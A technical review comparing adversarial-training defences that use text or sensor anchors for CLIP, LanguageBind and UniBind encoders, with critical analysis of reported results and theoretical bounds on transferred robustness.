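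A superclass has no typical photograph, so the method averages the features of all images in the batch that belong to it. It does this in hyperbolic space, where distances grow without limit towards the edge. A tree of categories fits well into such a space, with general categories near the centre and specific ones further out. The extra room near the edge allows wider margins between specific classes. Additional penalties keep each category closer to the centre than the classes below it.

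Unlike the other methods, this one also attacks the text embeddings during training and adjusts the last layer of the text encoder, so its text anchors are not strictly fixed.

On the same 15 datasets as AGFT, it reached 62.1% clean accuracy and 44.3% under PGD at 1/255, each only about half a point better than the best earlier method in the comparison. The clearest test of the text used five different category trees over the same images and classes. The four additional trees together raised robust accuracy by about one point, to 45.4%, and clean accuracy to 62.5%.

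### Why results from different papers don't line up

These gains come from separate papers, and differences in test conditions often change the results by more than the gains. The table shows five of the papers' average results, in percent, for the same older methods under AutoAttack. The AGFT, hierarchy and SAFT papers averaged over the same 15 datasets, while the AdvFLYP and QT-AFT papers each used a different set.

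| Paper | Encoder | Training images | Budget | TeCoA | FARE | TGA-ZSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues (AGFT) | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 1/255 | 37.0 | – | 39.9 |
| *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 1/255 | 37.6 | 37.2 | – |
| Xing and colleagues (AdvFLYP) | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 1/255 | 32.2 | 21.0 | 0.07 |
| Zhang and colleagues (SAFT) | ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 23.6 | – | 28.9 |
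| *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (QT-AFT) | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 21.8 | 22.4 | 10.3 |

The results vary partly because TinyImageNet has 200 classes instead of 1,000, and 4/255 is a much harder test than 1/255. But the first three rows differ even though they use the same encoder, training images and budget. FARE's robust accuracy is 37.2% in one and 21.0% in another, although its clean accuracy is close to 60% in both. The lower figure probably reflects a weak training run, since TRAG also reports almost 39% for FARE at this budget. AdvFLYP's large lead over FARE is therefore not good evidence for web text.

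The results for TGA-ZSR conflict even more. Xing and colleagues measured 37.9% accuracy under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack. A drop this large can mean that the defence only keeps PGD from finding the direction of successful attacks, but it can also come from an error in the test. Zhang and colleagues found no such drop, and nobody has explained the difference. This also matters for SAFT, which uses TGA-ZSR's loss.

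It is fairer to compare AGFT and AdvFLYP on only the 13 datasets that appear in both papers, and to measure each against the TeCoA baseline in its own paper. On those datasets under AutoAttack, AGFT reaches 43.8%, a gain of 5.2 points over its baseline of 38.6%. AdvFLYP reaches 40.4%, a gain of 5.9 points over its baseline of 34.4%. These results don't show whether soft scores or web text work better. The two could also be combined, because AdvFLYP's logit term already compares probabilities over a list of texts, and AGFT's soft target could use captions in place of class names.

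## Anchors for thermal, audio, video and other sensors

Robots and vehicles also use microphones, thermal cameras and laser scanners, and attacks mislead the encoders for these sensors as easily as they mislead image encoders. LanguageBind and UniBind provide text anchors for these sensors because both place every sensor's embeddings in a space shared with text. In 2025, Lu and Liao and colleagues trained such encoders against text anchors and reported large gains in robustness, but much of their evidence is weaker than it looks. Another approach uses one sensor's embeddings as anchors for another's, but the evidence on it is only indirect.

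### How RLBind trains an encoder

Lu's method, RLBind, takes LanguageBind's encoders for images, audio, thermal pictures and video and trains each of them in two stages. The first stage is FARE. The second stage uses labels and minimises

L = CE(clean) + CE(attacked) + λ·L_match

CE is the cross-entropy with the class texts as anchors, so the second term is essentially TeCoA's loss. The third term makes the clean and attacked features score alike against every anchor. If s_c is the clean feature's similarity to the anchor for class c, and s′_c is the attacked feature's similarity to the same anchor, the squared version of the term is

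L_match = (1/C) Σ_c (s_c − s′_c)²

where C is the number of classes. Another version turns both sets of scores into probabilities and adds up the KL divergences in both directions.

L_match does not use the correct label. If the encoder classifies a clean image of a dog as a wolf, the term is zero as long as the attacked image looks equally like a wolf. Unlike in FARE, both features come from the encoder being trained, so moving the clean feature can also lower L_match. The cross-entropy terms have to keep both features near the right anchor.

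Lu trained for one pass over the data using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The table shows accuracy in percent on clean inputs, under APGD at 2/255, and under APGD at 4/255, in that order. The training budget is in brackets.

| Input | LanguageBind | Stage 1 (2/255) | Both stages (2/255) | Stage 1 (4/255) | Both stages (4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
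| Images (ImageNet) | 74.1 / 9.1 / 2.8 | 70.6 / 42.5 / 15.7 | 75.4 / 56.8 / 28.5 | 76.0 / 38.1 / 21.1 | 77.4 / 51.6 / 33.0 |
| Audio (ESC-50) | 94.8 / 19.5 / 14.3 | 88.3 / 38.5 / 17.3 | 88.5 / 41.3 / 18.0 | 83.8 / 26.3 / 14.5 | 92.5 / 34.3 / 18.0 |
| Thermal (LLVIP) | 81.7 / 23.9 / 21.2 | 68.6 / 48.7 / 48.4 | 90.0 / 90.0 / 90.0 | 62.5 / 49.0 / 48.8 | 85.0 / 85.0 / 85.0 |
| Video (MSR-VTT) | 42.7 / 1.2 / 0.1 | 39.6 / 18.5 / 12.4 | 45.3 / 31.6 / 24.7 | 32.1 / 26.8 / 23.8 | 51.6 / 39.0 / 32.6 |

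On images, the second stage adds 12 to 14 points of robust accuracy and brings clean accuracy slightly above LanguageBind's. Audio benefits least. At 4/255, the fully trained audio encoders get 18% of clips right, compared with 14% for the undefended encoder.

### Which part of the loss does the work

Lu also ran the second stage on images while leaving out parts of the loss. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 2/255 and 4/255.

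| Loss in stage 2 | Trained at 2/255 | Trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cross-entropy only | 79.8 / 26.7 / 13.1 | 80.2 / 40.2 / 15.0 |
| Clean and attacked cross-entropy | 74.8 / 56.1 / 27.6 | 76.9 / 49.5 / 32.6 |
| Both, with squared score matching | 75.4 / 56.8 / 28.5 | 77.4 / 51.6 / 33.0 |
| Both, with KL score matching | 74.3 / 57.6 / 32.1 | 69.9 / 55.1 / 38.4 |

For the encoder trained at 2/255, cross-entropy on attacked images more than doubles robust accuracy, while squared score matching raises it only from 56.1% to 56.8%. Lu still chose the squared version for the main results and credits it with a pivotal role. The KL version does more at 4/255, raising robust accuracy by 4.5 points for one encoder and almost six for the other, although the second loses seven points of clean accuracy.

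The squared version may do so little because the text anchors point in similar directions. With plain dot products as scores, it equals ΔᵀMΔ, the same form as TRAG's penalty, where Δ is the difference between the clean and attacked features and M is the average of aaᵀ over all the anchors a. If LanguageBind's text anchors lie as close together as CLIP's, about three quarters of the penalty's total weight falls on the one direction they share. Movement in that direction raises or lowers all the scores together and hardly affects which class scores highest. Such shifts don't affect the KL version, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

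Lu compared six ways to measure the similarity between a feature e and an anchor t. The table shows results for the image encoder trained at 2/255 with squared score matching.

| Similarity measure | Formula | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | e·t | 75.4 | 56.8 | 28.5 |
| Bilinear | eᵀWt, with W learned | 70.6 | 51.4 | 23.7 |
| Cosine | e·t / (‖e‖‖t‖) | 65.7 | 43.7 | 18.5 |
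| Scaled dot product | α(e·t) | 64.9 | 42.3 | 13.9 |
| Normalised distance | 1 − ‖e−t‖ / max(‖e‖, ‖t‖) | 60.6 | 39.5 | 18.3 |
| Small neural network | learned from e and t together | 26.9 | 19.2 | 13.8 |
| No score matching | – | 74.8 | 56.1 | 27.6 |

Only the plain dot product beats leaving the term out. With the scaled dot product, robust accuracy at 2/255 is 14 points lower than without the term, which is strange. Lu gives 1/√d as one choice for the multiplier α, where d is the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions, that would make the squared term 768 times smaller, which should be almost the same as removing it. A likely explanation is that the measure also supplied the class scores for the cross-entropy. A small multiplier there makes the scores of all 1,000 classes nearly equal, so training has little effect. In that case, the comparison mostly reflects the range of the scores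 and doesn't show that the dot product is the best way to compare a sensor with a text.

The number of weights Lu trained mattered far more than the matching term. When Lu updated all the image encoder's weights instead of using LoRA, FARE alone at 4/255 reached 59.2% robust accuracy at 2/255 and 49.1% at 4/255, both well above what the full two-stage method achieved with LoRA. Adding the second stage raised these figures to 69.1% and 57.5%.

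### How far to trust the RLBind results

Lu tested the first stage on the full test sets but the second on only ten examples per class, or all of them if a class had fewer. For ImageNet that is about 10,000 images, which gives a margin of error of around one point. The other test sets are much smaller.

The thermal set has two classes, which gives 20 images. An accuracy of 90% means 18 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70 to 97%, and 85% means 17, with an interval of about 64 to 95%. Accuracy stays the same under attack probably because the attack changed none of the 18 correct answers. With so few images, this could easily happen even if the attack worked on one image in ten. The second stage probably helped, since both intervals are entirely above the first stage's 49%, but the size of the gain is unknown.

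For video, the percentages are consistent with a sample of 190 clips, which gives a margin of error of about seven points. The gains in robust accuracy, 9 to 13 points, are larger than this margin. The encoder trained at 2/255 appears to beat LanguageBind by 2.5 points on clean video, but that could be chance. Sampling equal numbers of clips from each class can also change the average, because it gives rare classes more weight than they have in the full test set.

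The audio comparison is fairer because both stages used the same 400 clips, since ESC-50's test split has only eight per class. It also shows the smallest gains. For the encoder trained at 2/255, the second stage classified 11 more clips correctly at 2/255 and three more at 4/255. The encoder trained at 4/255 improved more, by 32 clips at 2/255 and 14 at 4/255.

None of these results shows that the robustness transfers to new classes. Lu trained and tested on the same four datasets, and the second stage used their labels. RLBind's 14-point gain over its FARE stage on ImageNet may come with lower clean accuracy on other datasets, as TeCoA's lead over FARE did. Ordinary training on the labels could also produce the recovery in clean accuracy that Lu describes as better generalisation. In the ablation, clean cross-entropy alone raised clean accuracy to about 80%.

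With all weights trained at 2/255, FARE raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from LanguageBind's 74.1% to 77.9%. An encoder trained without labels to copy the original should not beat it by almost four points, so the baseline and the trained encoders may have been tested under different conditions.

### Correcting features with a small head

Liao and colleagues wanted a cheaper defence that leaves the encoder alone. They add a small network, called a head, which takes the encoder's feature and outputs a corrected one. The head first learns to reproduce clean features without changing them. It then trains on attacked inputs with one of three losses:

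- *Clean-feature matching* minimises the squared distance between the head's output for the attacked input and the first-stage head's output for the clean input.
- *Fixed centres* uses cross-entropy against UniBind's class centres, which serve as text anchors.
- The *contrastive loss* pulls together clean and attacked inputs of the same class and pushes apart those of different classes. It needs no text. Liao and colleagues say that it needs no labels either, but their formula uses class labels to decide which pairs belong together.

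Training a head took under three hours on one consumer graphics card for most input types and about 16 hours for video. Training used one of AutoAttack's component attacks, at 8/255. The table shows UniBind's percentage accuracy, first on clean inputs and then under attack at 8/255. Event cameras record changes in brightness, and point clouds are sets of points in 3D space.

| Input | No defence | Clean-feature matching | Fixed centres | Contrastive loss |
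|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (ImageNet) | 82.9 / 0.3 | 74.4 / 2.7 | 63.8 / 4.7 | 82.8 / 5.3 |
| Images (Places365) | 38.6 / 0.0 | 34.9 / 5.5 | 34.9 / 11.5 | 36.7 / 6.6 |
| Video (MSR-VTT) | 34.7 / 13.7 | 38.0 / 19.2 | 62.9 / 61.5 | 43.8 / 34.0 |
| Video (UCF-101) | 74.3 / 12.5 | 75.1 / 34.6 | 51.1 / 48.7 | 73.4 / 30.2 |
| Event camera (N-ImageNet) | 12.7 / 2.7 | 12.7 / 4.7 | 14.1 / 10.8 | 15.5 / 10.1 |
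| Point clouds (ModelNet40) | 71.8 / 0.0 | 47.8 / 48.7 | 31.0 / 61.5 | 49.6 / 34.8 |
| Thermal (LLVIP) | 72.9 / 0.2 | 63.1 / 75.2 | 74.5 / 98.6 | 83.5 / 17.6 |
| Audio (ESC-50) | 70.6 / 1.5 | 19.5 / 30.9 | 40.1 / 48.3 | 63.5 / 15.1 |

The contrastive loss scored higher than the fixed centres on ImageNet at 2/255 (14.5% against 9.3%) but lower on Places365, a dataset of scenes (8.4% against 12.1%), so the ImageNet result alone is not strong evidence against text anchors.

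Temperature may also have put the fixed centres at a disadvantage on ImageNet. Their cross-entropy uses unscaled cosines, equivalent to a temperature of 1, while the contrastive loss uses 0.07. With 1,000 classes and a temperature of 1, even a feature with a cosine of 1 to its own centre and −1 to all the others would get a probability below 1% for the correct class. The loss therefore stays high for a good feature and keeps pushing it away from every wrong centre. LAAT did train well at a temperature of 1, but its anchors were spread apart first.

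### Why accuracy cannot rise under attack

With fixed centres, accuracy on thermal images rose from 74.5% without an attack to 93.0% under attack at 2/255, 97.6% at 4/255 and 98.6% at 8/255. Point clouds and audio also scored higher under attack than on clean inputs. A proper attack on the final model cannot produce these results.

An input counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly after every change the budget allows, including no change, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. It also can't rise as the budget grows, for the reason given for the TIMA tests. But on the 1,000 thermal test pictures, the attack at 8/255 must have corrected at least 241 wrong answers.

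How Liao and colleagues made the attacked inputs probably explains this. They generated the training attacks in advance, so the attacks were not adapted to the head as it learned. They define the test attack using the frozen encoder and its class centres, and do not say whether the attack passed through the trained head. If it didn't, the test measured only whether the head could undo attacks on a different model.

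On a two-class dataset, such attacks can reveal the correct class. An attack on the original encoder pushes person images towards "background" and background images towards "person". The head can learn to recognise the traces of each push and give the opposite answer. Larger changes leave clearer traces, which fits the rise from 93.0% to 98.6%. Training also used the 8/255 budget. The audio features show a similar effect. With fixed centres, their average cosine similarity to the correct centre rises from 0.45 on clean clips to 0.53 on clips attacked at 8/255, whereas an attack on the whole system should lower it.

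The rule for when to stop training could make this worse. Liao and colleagues chose the stopping point using a score weighted one quarter on clean accuracy and three quarters on accuracy under attack. A head that specialises in recognising old attacks does well on that score even if it ruins accuracy on clean inputs, as clean-feature matching did when it cut clean audio accuracy from 70.6% to 19.5%. The results also depend heavily on the head's size. With fixed centres, clean audio accuracy was 23.4% for a small head, 40.1% for a medium one and 17.3% for a large one.

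The same doubt applies to the image results, although accuracy there falls under attack as it should. Liao and colleagues appear to have tested all six kinds of input in the same way, so the comparison of 14.5% with 9.3% may not hold against an attack on the encoder and head together. Also, if the attacker can give a dog photo the same feature as a real cat photo, no head can tell the two apart, because the feature is all it receives. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the encoder may not be enough when an attack badly corrupts its features.

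### Another sensor as the anchor

Both studies took each sensor's anchors from text. An image encoder could instead be trained to match the features of attacked photographs to the fixed embedding of, say, a thermal picture of the same scene. No published experiment seems to test this directly.

Such a test would be easy to set up. LLVIP pairs each thermal picture with an ordinary photograph of the same scene, though Lu and Liao and colleagues used it only as a thermal dataset. The test could use the same contrastive loss as with captions, replacing the text embeddings with embeddings from the frozen thermal encoder. This loss suits the test better than plain distance, because matching embeddings from different encoders can lie far apart, as those of photographs and captions do in CLIP. Forcing a photograph's feature onto its thermal anchor would move it far from the position other software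 relies on.

Anchor quality would also limit the method. LanguageBind misclassifies about a fifth of LLVIP's thermal images even with only two classes, so many anchors would lie on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Audio anchors may be better for things that make a recognisable sound, since LanguageBind classifies about 95% of ESC-50 correctly, but they would not help with a photograph of something silent, such as a parked car.

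The closest experiment trains two encoders towards each other, so neither provides a fixed anchor. In *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, Tian and Xu (2021) built a network that recognises events by joining features from a video frame and its sound. They trained one version with an extra loss that raises the cosine similarity between the audio and visual features, and another with a loss that lowers it. The table gives accuracy in percent on recordings of 11 musical instruments under a one-step attack.

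| Training | Clean | Audio attacked | Image attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 88.5 | 51.9 | 45.2 | 15.4 |
| Features pulled together | 89.4 | 52.9 | 45.2 | 31.7 |
| Features pushed apart | 91.4 | 70.2 | 46.2 | 36.5 |

Pulling the features together made no difference when only the image was attacked. Pushing them apart classified one more of the 104 clips correctly, so these results don't distinguish the methods. On Kinetics-Sounds, a larger dataset with 27 kinds of human activity, pulling the features together raised accuracy under an image attack from 26.4% to 29.6%. The gain is small, and the one-step attack is weak. In a separate test on the instrument recordings, image attacks reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 25.0% with one step and 1.9% with multi-step PGD.

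Tian and Xu argue that making two sensors' features alike removes information that only one sensor has. A fixed sensor anchor could also remove such information. A thermal picture contains no colours or printed words, so training an encoder only to match it does not reward keeping them. Adding clean-feature matching to the loss would probably help, as it does with text anchors.

Training one network to copy another that uses different sensors is an established way to improve accuracy. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a method that does this for camera-radar detectors. Sensor anchoring would apply the same idea to attacked inputs.

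### Why a second sensor does not automatically protect the first

Most research on attacks against several sensors concerns fusion, in which a model uses all the sensors' readings to make a decision. An anchor can instead come from recordings used only in training, so the finished encoder needs only the image. An attacker who can tamper with both sensors at test time threatens fusion but can't change the training recordings. The fusion results apply more directly to systems that would correct an image feature with a second sensor's live reading.

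A clean second sensor does little to protect an ordinary fusion model when the first is attacked. In Tian and Xu's tests on musical instruments, a network that used only video was 81.7% accurate. A network that combined video and sound was 13.5% accurate under a PGD attack on the sound, even though its video was clean. The attack made the audio feature strong enough to outweigh the video.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) found the same weakness with three sensors and proposed a defence in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*. A small network compares the three features and estimates which one, if any, is inconsistent with the others. The model then gives most weight to a combination that leaves out that sensor. They trained this part on attacked inputs and kept the original encoders frozen. The next table shows average precision, a detection score out of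 100, for cars in the KITTI driving dataset. The attacker had a budget of 16/256 and full knowledge of the defence.

| Model | Clean | Camera attacked | Lidar attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fusion | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Fusion that leaves out the odd sensor | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Model without the attacked sensor | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and stereo depth estimates it from two camera views. The defended model performs nearly as well as one that never uses the attacked sensor. This is much better evidence than Liao and colleagues' because the attacks targeted the whole defended system. The defence also depends on redundancy between sensors. On kitchen videos, where vision, motion and sound share less information, it recognised 16.8% of actions under a visual attack, compared with 31.4% on clean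 video.

The defence needs at least two clean sensors to outvote the attacked one, and Yang and colleagues attacked only one at a time. The assumption that only one input is corrupted may not hold on KITTI, where the stereo depth map comes from camera images, so someone who tampers with the cameras could change both the picture and the depth map. With only two sensors, a system can't tell from a disagreement alone which one is wrong.

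### Attacks on both sensors at once

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, designed an attack on sound and video together. It raises the classification loss and lowers the cosine similarity between the audio and visual features. They had noticed that attacks that fooled more unfamiliar models also left these features less alike. The attack also favours changes whose effect stays steady over time. It succeeded 95.2% of the time across eight audio-visual models, including the one used to make the attacks.

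They then tested several defences, and their own version of adversarial training beat the next best by only 2.3 percentage points. The defences that trained on attacked inputs beat the others, which included Tian and Xu's, by 10.9 points. Pushing features apart or cleaning them up is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial training, which a sensor anchor would most likely need as well.

Joint attacks can also be carried out in the physical world. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) cites a 2021 paper on physical attacks against driving systems that combine cameras with lidar. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 500 papers, lists the fragility of combined sensing among the field's overlooked problems.

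### Hardening one sensor can weaken another

Adversarial training on one sensor can make a fusion model more vulnerable to attacks on the other. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained detectors that combine a camera with lidar, some merging the two inputs at the start and others merging the features near the end. Before any adversarial training, both kinds were more accurate than camera-only or lidar-only detectors, and they withstood attacks on one sensor better than a detector that used only that sensor. This is consistent with Tian and Xu's finding, because they compared the attacked combined model with a model that used only the clean sensor.

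Training on attacks that could change the whole camera image made the detectors much more vulnerable to lidar attacks. Training on lidar attacks also made them more vulnerable to camera attacks, but less so. The one exception was a late-merging detector trained on lidar attacks confined to the area around cars, which stayed as robust to camera attacks as before.

Part of this effect is general damage to the model. After training on whole-image attacks, the early-merging detector's score on clean data fell from 0.361 to 0.200, so it starts from a lower score when someone attacks the lidar. Training on attacks against both sensors reduced the problem, but it made the model only slightly more robust than no adversarial training did, and not in every test. Stronger training might do better, since Wang and colleagues trained with a fast, one-step attack. They also tested on only 202 driving scenes.

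The risk is different for LanguageBind, where each sensor has its own encoder. Hardening the image encoder doesn't change the audio encoder's weights, so audio classification stays the same. But it can change how well images match sounds, because the image embeddings have moved. Lu did not test this. Liao and colleagues say they assessed retrieval across sensors, but their tables contain no results for it. Someone who wants to search sounds with a photograph, or use one sensor to check another, would need to measure those matches again after training.

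## Why robustness to an anchor may carry over to other tasks

TeCoA trains an encoder to resist attacks aimed at 1,000 ImageNet class names, most of them objects and animals, but the encoder also resists some attacks on other kinds of picture. On 397 types of scene, Cui and colleagues measured 17.7% robust accuracy for TeCoA at 2/255, against 0.5% for the original CLIP. There are four plausible explanations:

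- Related classes have neighbouring texts, so an encoder that keeps attacked dogs near "dog" will also keep attacked foxes near "fox".
- The anchor cannot drift with the encoder during training.
- An attack on the pixels cannot move the anchor.
- Text embeddings mark the directions in feature space that later tasks will use.

### A fixed target is not special to text

Training works less well when the target features change. PMG-AFT did worse when it took its reference features from attacked images, and Xing and colleagues got worse results when they also trained AdvFLYP's text encoder.

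But FARE's clean features are as fixed as a text. Numeric class labels are fixed too, yet adversarial training with those labels ruins CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. A fixed target helps training, but it doesn't explain why robustness carries over to new tasks or why text should work better than another target.

A text anchor is also safe only from attackers who can change the image but not the text. Cui and colleagues tested caption retrieval on Flickr30k with BERT-Attack, which changes words in the captions but not the images. The average of top-1 and top-10 recall fell from 81.1% to 41.9% for TeCoA and from 89.2% to 54.2% for TRAG.

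### What anchoring guarantees for a new text

Elementary algebra shows when protection can extend to a text outside the training list. Scale all features and embeddings to length 1, and let d be the shift that an attack causes in an image feature. Let a₁ to a_n be the training anchors and t the new text. Any t can be written as a weighted sum of the anchors plus a remainder r:

t = Σ cᵢaᵢ + r

The attack changes the image's cosine with t by d·t, which equals Σ cᵢ(d·aᵢ) + d·r. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

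|d·t| ≤ Σ |cᵢ||d·aᵢ| + ‖d‖‖r‖

Successful anchoring makes the terms d·aᵢ small. This also protects the new text if its embedding is close to a combination of training anchors with modest weights. Large weights amplify any remaining shift along the anchors, and if the remainder is large, the rest of the shift can affect how well the image matches the new text.

Suppose the anchors for "dog" and "cat" are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the attack shifts the image feature by a distance of 0.2 but can change its cosine with either anchor by at most 0.02.

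| New text | Embedding | Weight on each anchor | Length of remainder | Limit on change in cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fox" | (0.88, 0.44, 0.18) | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.058 |
| "truck" | (0.48, 0.24, 0.84) | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.181 |
| "gravel" | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.200 |

For "fox", the limit is 2 × 0.55 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.18, or about 0.058. For "gravel", the limit is the full length of the shift. Bounding ‖d‖ alone, as FARE's inequality does, would guarantee the same limit.

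Weights become large when the anchors are close together. If "dog" and "wolf" are 10° apart, a text that lies in their plane at right angles to "dog" equals 5.76 times "wolf" minus 5.67 times "dog". The limit is then 0.229, which is worse than using no anchors. If the anchors are 80° apart, the weights are about 1.02 and −0.18, and the limit is 0.024. This is another possible reason to spread anchors apart, as LAAT does.

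One neighbouring text is not enough, because a cosine of 0.76, the average between CIFAR-100 class names, leaves a remainder of length 0.65. Reducing the remainder to 0.2 requires a cosine of 0.98. A weighted combination of many anchors can leave a much smaller remainder. ViT-B/32 embeddings have 512 dimensions, so 1,000 class names could in principle reproduce every text with no remainder, although some texts might need very large weights.

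TeCoA's cross-entropy gives a slightly different guarantee, because the loss does not change when an attack adds the same amount k to the cosine with every anchor. Suppose the difference between two new texts is t − t′ = Σ eᵢaᵢ + s, where s is the remainder. If the weights eᵢ add up to zero, k cancels out, and the attack has little effect on the choice between t and t′ as long as the weights and s are small. The guarantee therefore requires the difference between the two new texts to resemble differences between training texts.

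If neighbouring texts matter, protection should be poor for car models, because two models of car may differ in a way that no pair of ImageNet names does. In the tests by Cui and colleagues at 2/255, TeCoA kept 73% of its clean accuracy on the everyday objects in Caltech101 but only 24% on car models. But FARE, which uses no texts, kept 71% and 19%. Car models are probably easier to confuse, so the pattern is poor evidence that neighbouring texts matter.

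### Does text mark the right directions?

The algebra holds for any anchors, even meaningless ones. Text has an advantage over arbitrary vectors only if the texts used later lie near combinations of the training texts. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) relies on a similar idea when it projects attacked features onto the space spanned by the class texts to remove distortions that carry no meaning.

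Some evidence supports this. Li and colleagues found that models trained with CLIP's text embeddings as anchors were more robust on unseen classes than models trained with evenly spaced anchors that had no meaning. Richer texts, which should cover more directions in feature space, also improved robustness on new datasets, using captions in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* and web text in AdvFLYP.

Cui and colleagues also checked the premise directly by comparing TRAG's penalty, built from ImageNet class names, with the directions in which the class texts of other datasets differ. Before any fine-tuning, the penalty matched those directions better than clean-feature matching or probability matching did.

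The effect on accuracy was much smaller. They combined TeCoA's loss with six penalties, trained ViT-B/32 with each at 2/255 and averaged the results over 16 datasets. In one control, they assigned each class name the penalty matrix of another class. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Penalty added to TeCoA's loss | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-feature matching (all directions equal) | 58.69 | 34.44 |
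| Probability matching | 54.81 | 34.91 |
| Both of these | 58.72 | 34.44 |
| TRAG, same matrix for every image | 58.92 | 34.66 |
| TRAG, matrices assigned to the wrong names | 58.83 | 34.76 |
| TRAG | 59.60 | 35.09 |

Assigning the wrong matrices lowered robust accuracy by only 0.33 points and clean accuracy by only 0.77 points. Differences this small could be chance variation between training runs. If text marks useful directions, most of the benefit seems to come from directions that many texts share, or from the label text already in TeCoA's loss.

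The label text seems to affect which way features move. Under attack, features moved slightly farther in the model trained with clean-feature matching and label text than in the FARE model (an average squared distance of 0.209 versus 0.194), but it kept 44.6% of the original model's correct answers, versus 39.7% for FARE. With TRAG, the distance was 0.271 and the model kept 46.3%. The training settings differ, so the label text may not explain the whole gap, but these results support the view that text helps identify which feature directions to protect.

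### Labels without meaning

An older experiment seems to show that labels need no meaning. In *Beyond Categorical Label Representations for Image Classification*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) trained three standard image networks to produce spectrograms of spoken class names. Each spectrogram was a 64-by-64 grid showing the strength of each pitch over time. The target spectrograms came from text-to-speech recordings of the class names in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A network's answer for an image was the class whose spectrogram was nearest to its output. Each class had only one recording, so its spectrogram was a fixed target, like an anchor.

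They then tried labels that contained less and less of the word:

- *Shuffled speech* cuts the spectrogram into 64 slices and puts them in a random order.
- *Gaussian compositions* are pictures of ten randomly placed blobs.
- *Random matrices* are grids of random numbers.
- *Constant matrices* have the same value in every cell, with a different value for each class.

Speech labels made all three networks much more robust than ordinary class labels did, on both datasets. But shuffled speech, blobs and random matrices worked about as well. Only the constant matrices did clearly worse than these, and they also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 89.4% with the largest ResNet, compared with 93.2% for ordinary labels and 92.7% for speech.

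Chen and colleagues conclude that labels work better when they have many dimensions and high entropy, meaning their values are varied and hard to predict. But in their own experiments, random labels with few dimensions gave similar robustness. The constant matrices may instead have failed because they all lie on a single line, so an attack that pushes the output along that line soon reaches another class.

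Taken at face value, the results count against both explanations that depend on meaning. The sound of the word "cat" contains no information about what cats look like, and the shuffled version isn't a recognisable sound. The results don't support the explanations based on a fixed target either, because ordinary class labels are equally fixed and did worse.

However, the attacks were too weak to show that these networks were robust. Chen and colleagues used a one-step attack and a five-step version of it, with no random restarts. The largest budget was 0.3 on normalised images, or about 15/255 in ordinary pixel values, which is large but doesn't make up for a poor search. The untargeted attack only pushed the output away from the correct grid, and the targeted attack tried only one randomly chosen wrong class. None of the networks had adversarial training, and networks without it are rarely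 robust at such budgets.

Similar defences have failed under better attacks. One defence, which gave each class a binary code, had a reported accuracy of 57% on CIFAR-10. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reduced this to under 5% by removing unstable steps from the calculation, targeting every wrong class and restarting the attack several times. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that networks trained on softened labels also resist simple gradient attacks but not attacks with larger steps and restarts. Chen and colleagues' networks would probably fail in the same way. Chen and colleagues also tested only on the training classes, so even a sound result would be little evidence of robustness on new tasks.

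### A guarantee that ignores the training target

Another account is that anchors help only by making features stable. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved two theorems that support it. They consider an encoder g followed by a linear layer W, so the class scores for image x are f(x) = Wg(x). Their measure of stability is the adversarial sensitivity S, the largest shift that an attack can cause in the feature, averaged over n images:

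S = (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of ‖g(xᵢ+δ) − g(xᵢ)‖

The first theorem limits how much an attack can raise the average loss. With probability at least 1 − ρ over the choice of images,

L_adv − L ≤ ‖W‖·C₁·S + C₂·√(ln(2/ρ)/(2n))

Here L and L_adv are the expected losses without and with an attack, C₁ limits how fast the loss can change with the class scores, and C₂ is the largest possible loss. How the size ‖W‖ is measured depends on the loss. For cross-entropy, ‖W‖ is the length of the longest row of W, and C₁ is 2. The last term is sampling error and shrinks as n grows. The rest follows because the feature shift times the row length limits the change in each score, and C₁ converts that into a change in loss.

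The second theorem concerns a single image. If the classifier's answer is y, no allowed attack can change it as long as

‖g(x+δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ min over j ≠ y of (f(x)_y − f(x)_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖

for every allowed δ. The right-hand side is the lead of the winning class over each rival, divided by the distance between their rows in W. CLIP's zero-shot classifier fits this form if the features have length 1 and the rows are text embeddings. Two texts with a cosine of 0.76 are 0.69 apart, so a lead of 0.05 is safe against a shift of up to 0.07.

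In both theorems, the encoder's training matters only through the stability of the features it produces, whether the target was a text, a clean feature or a class number. This favours feature stability over the anchor itself as the explanation for why robustness carries over. A text anchor is then one way to reduce S, and matching clean features is a more direct way.

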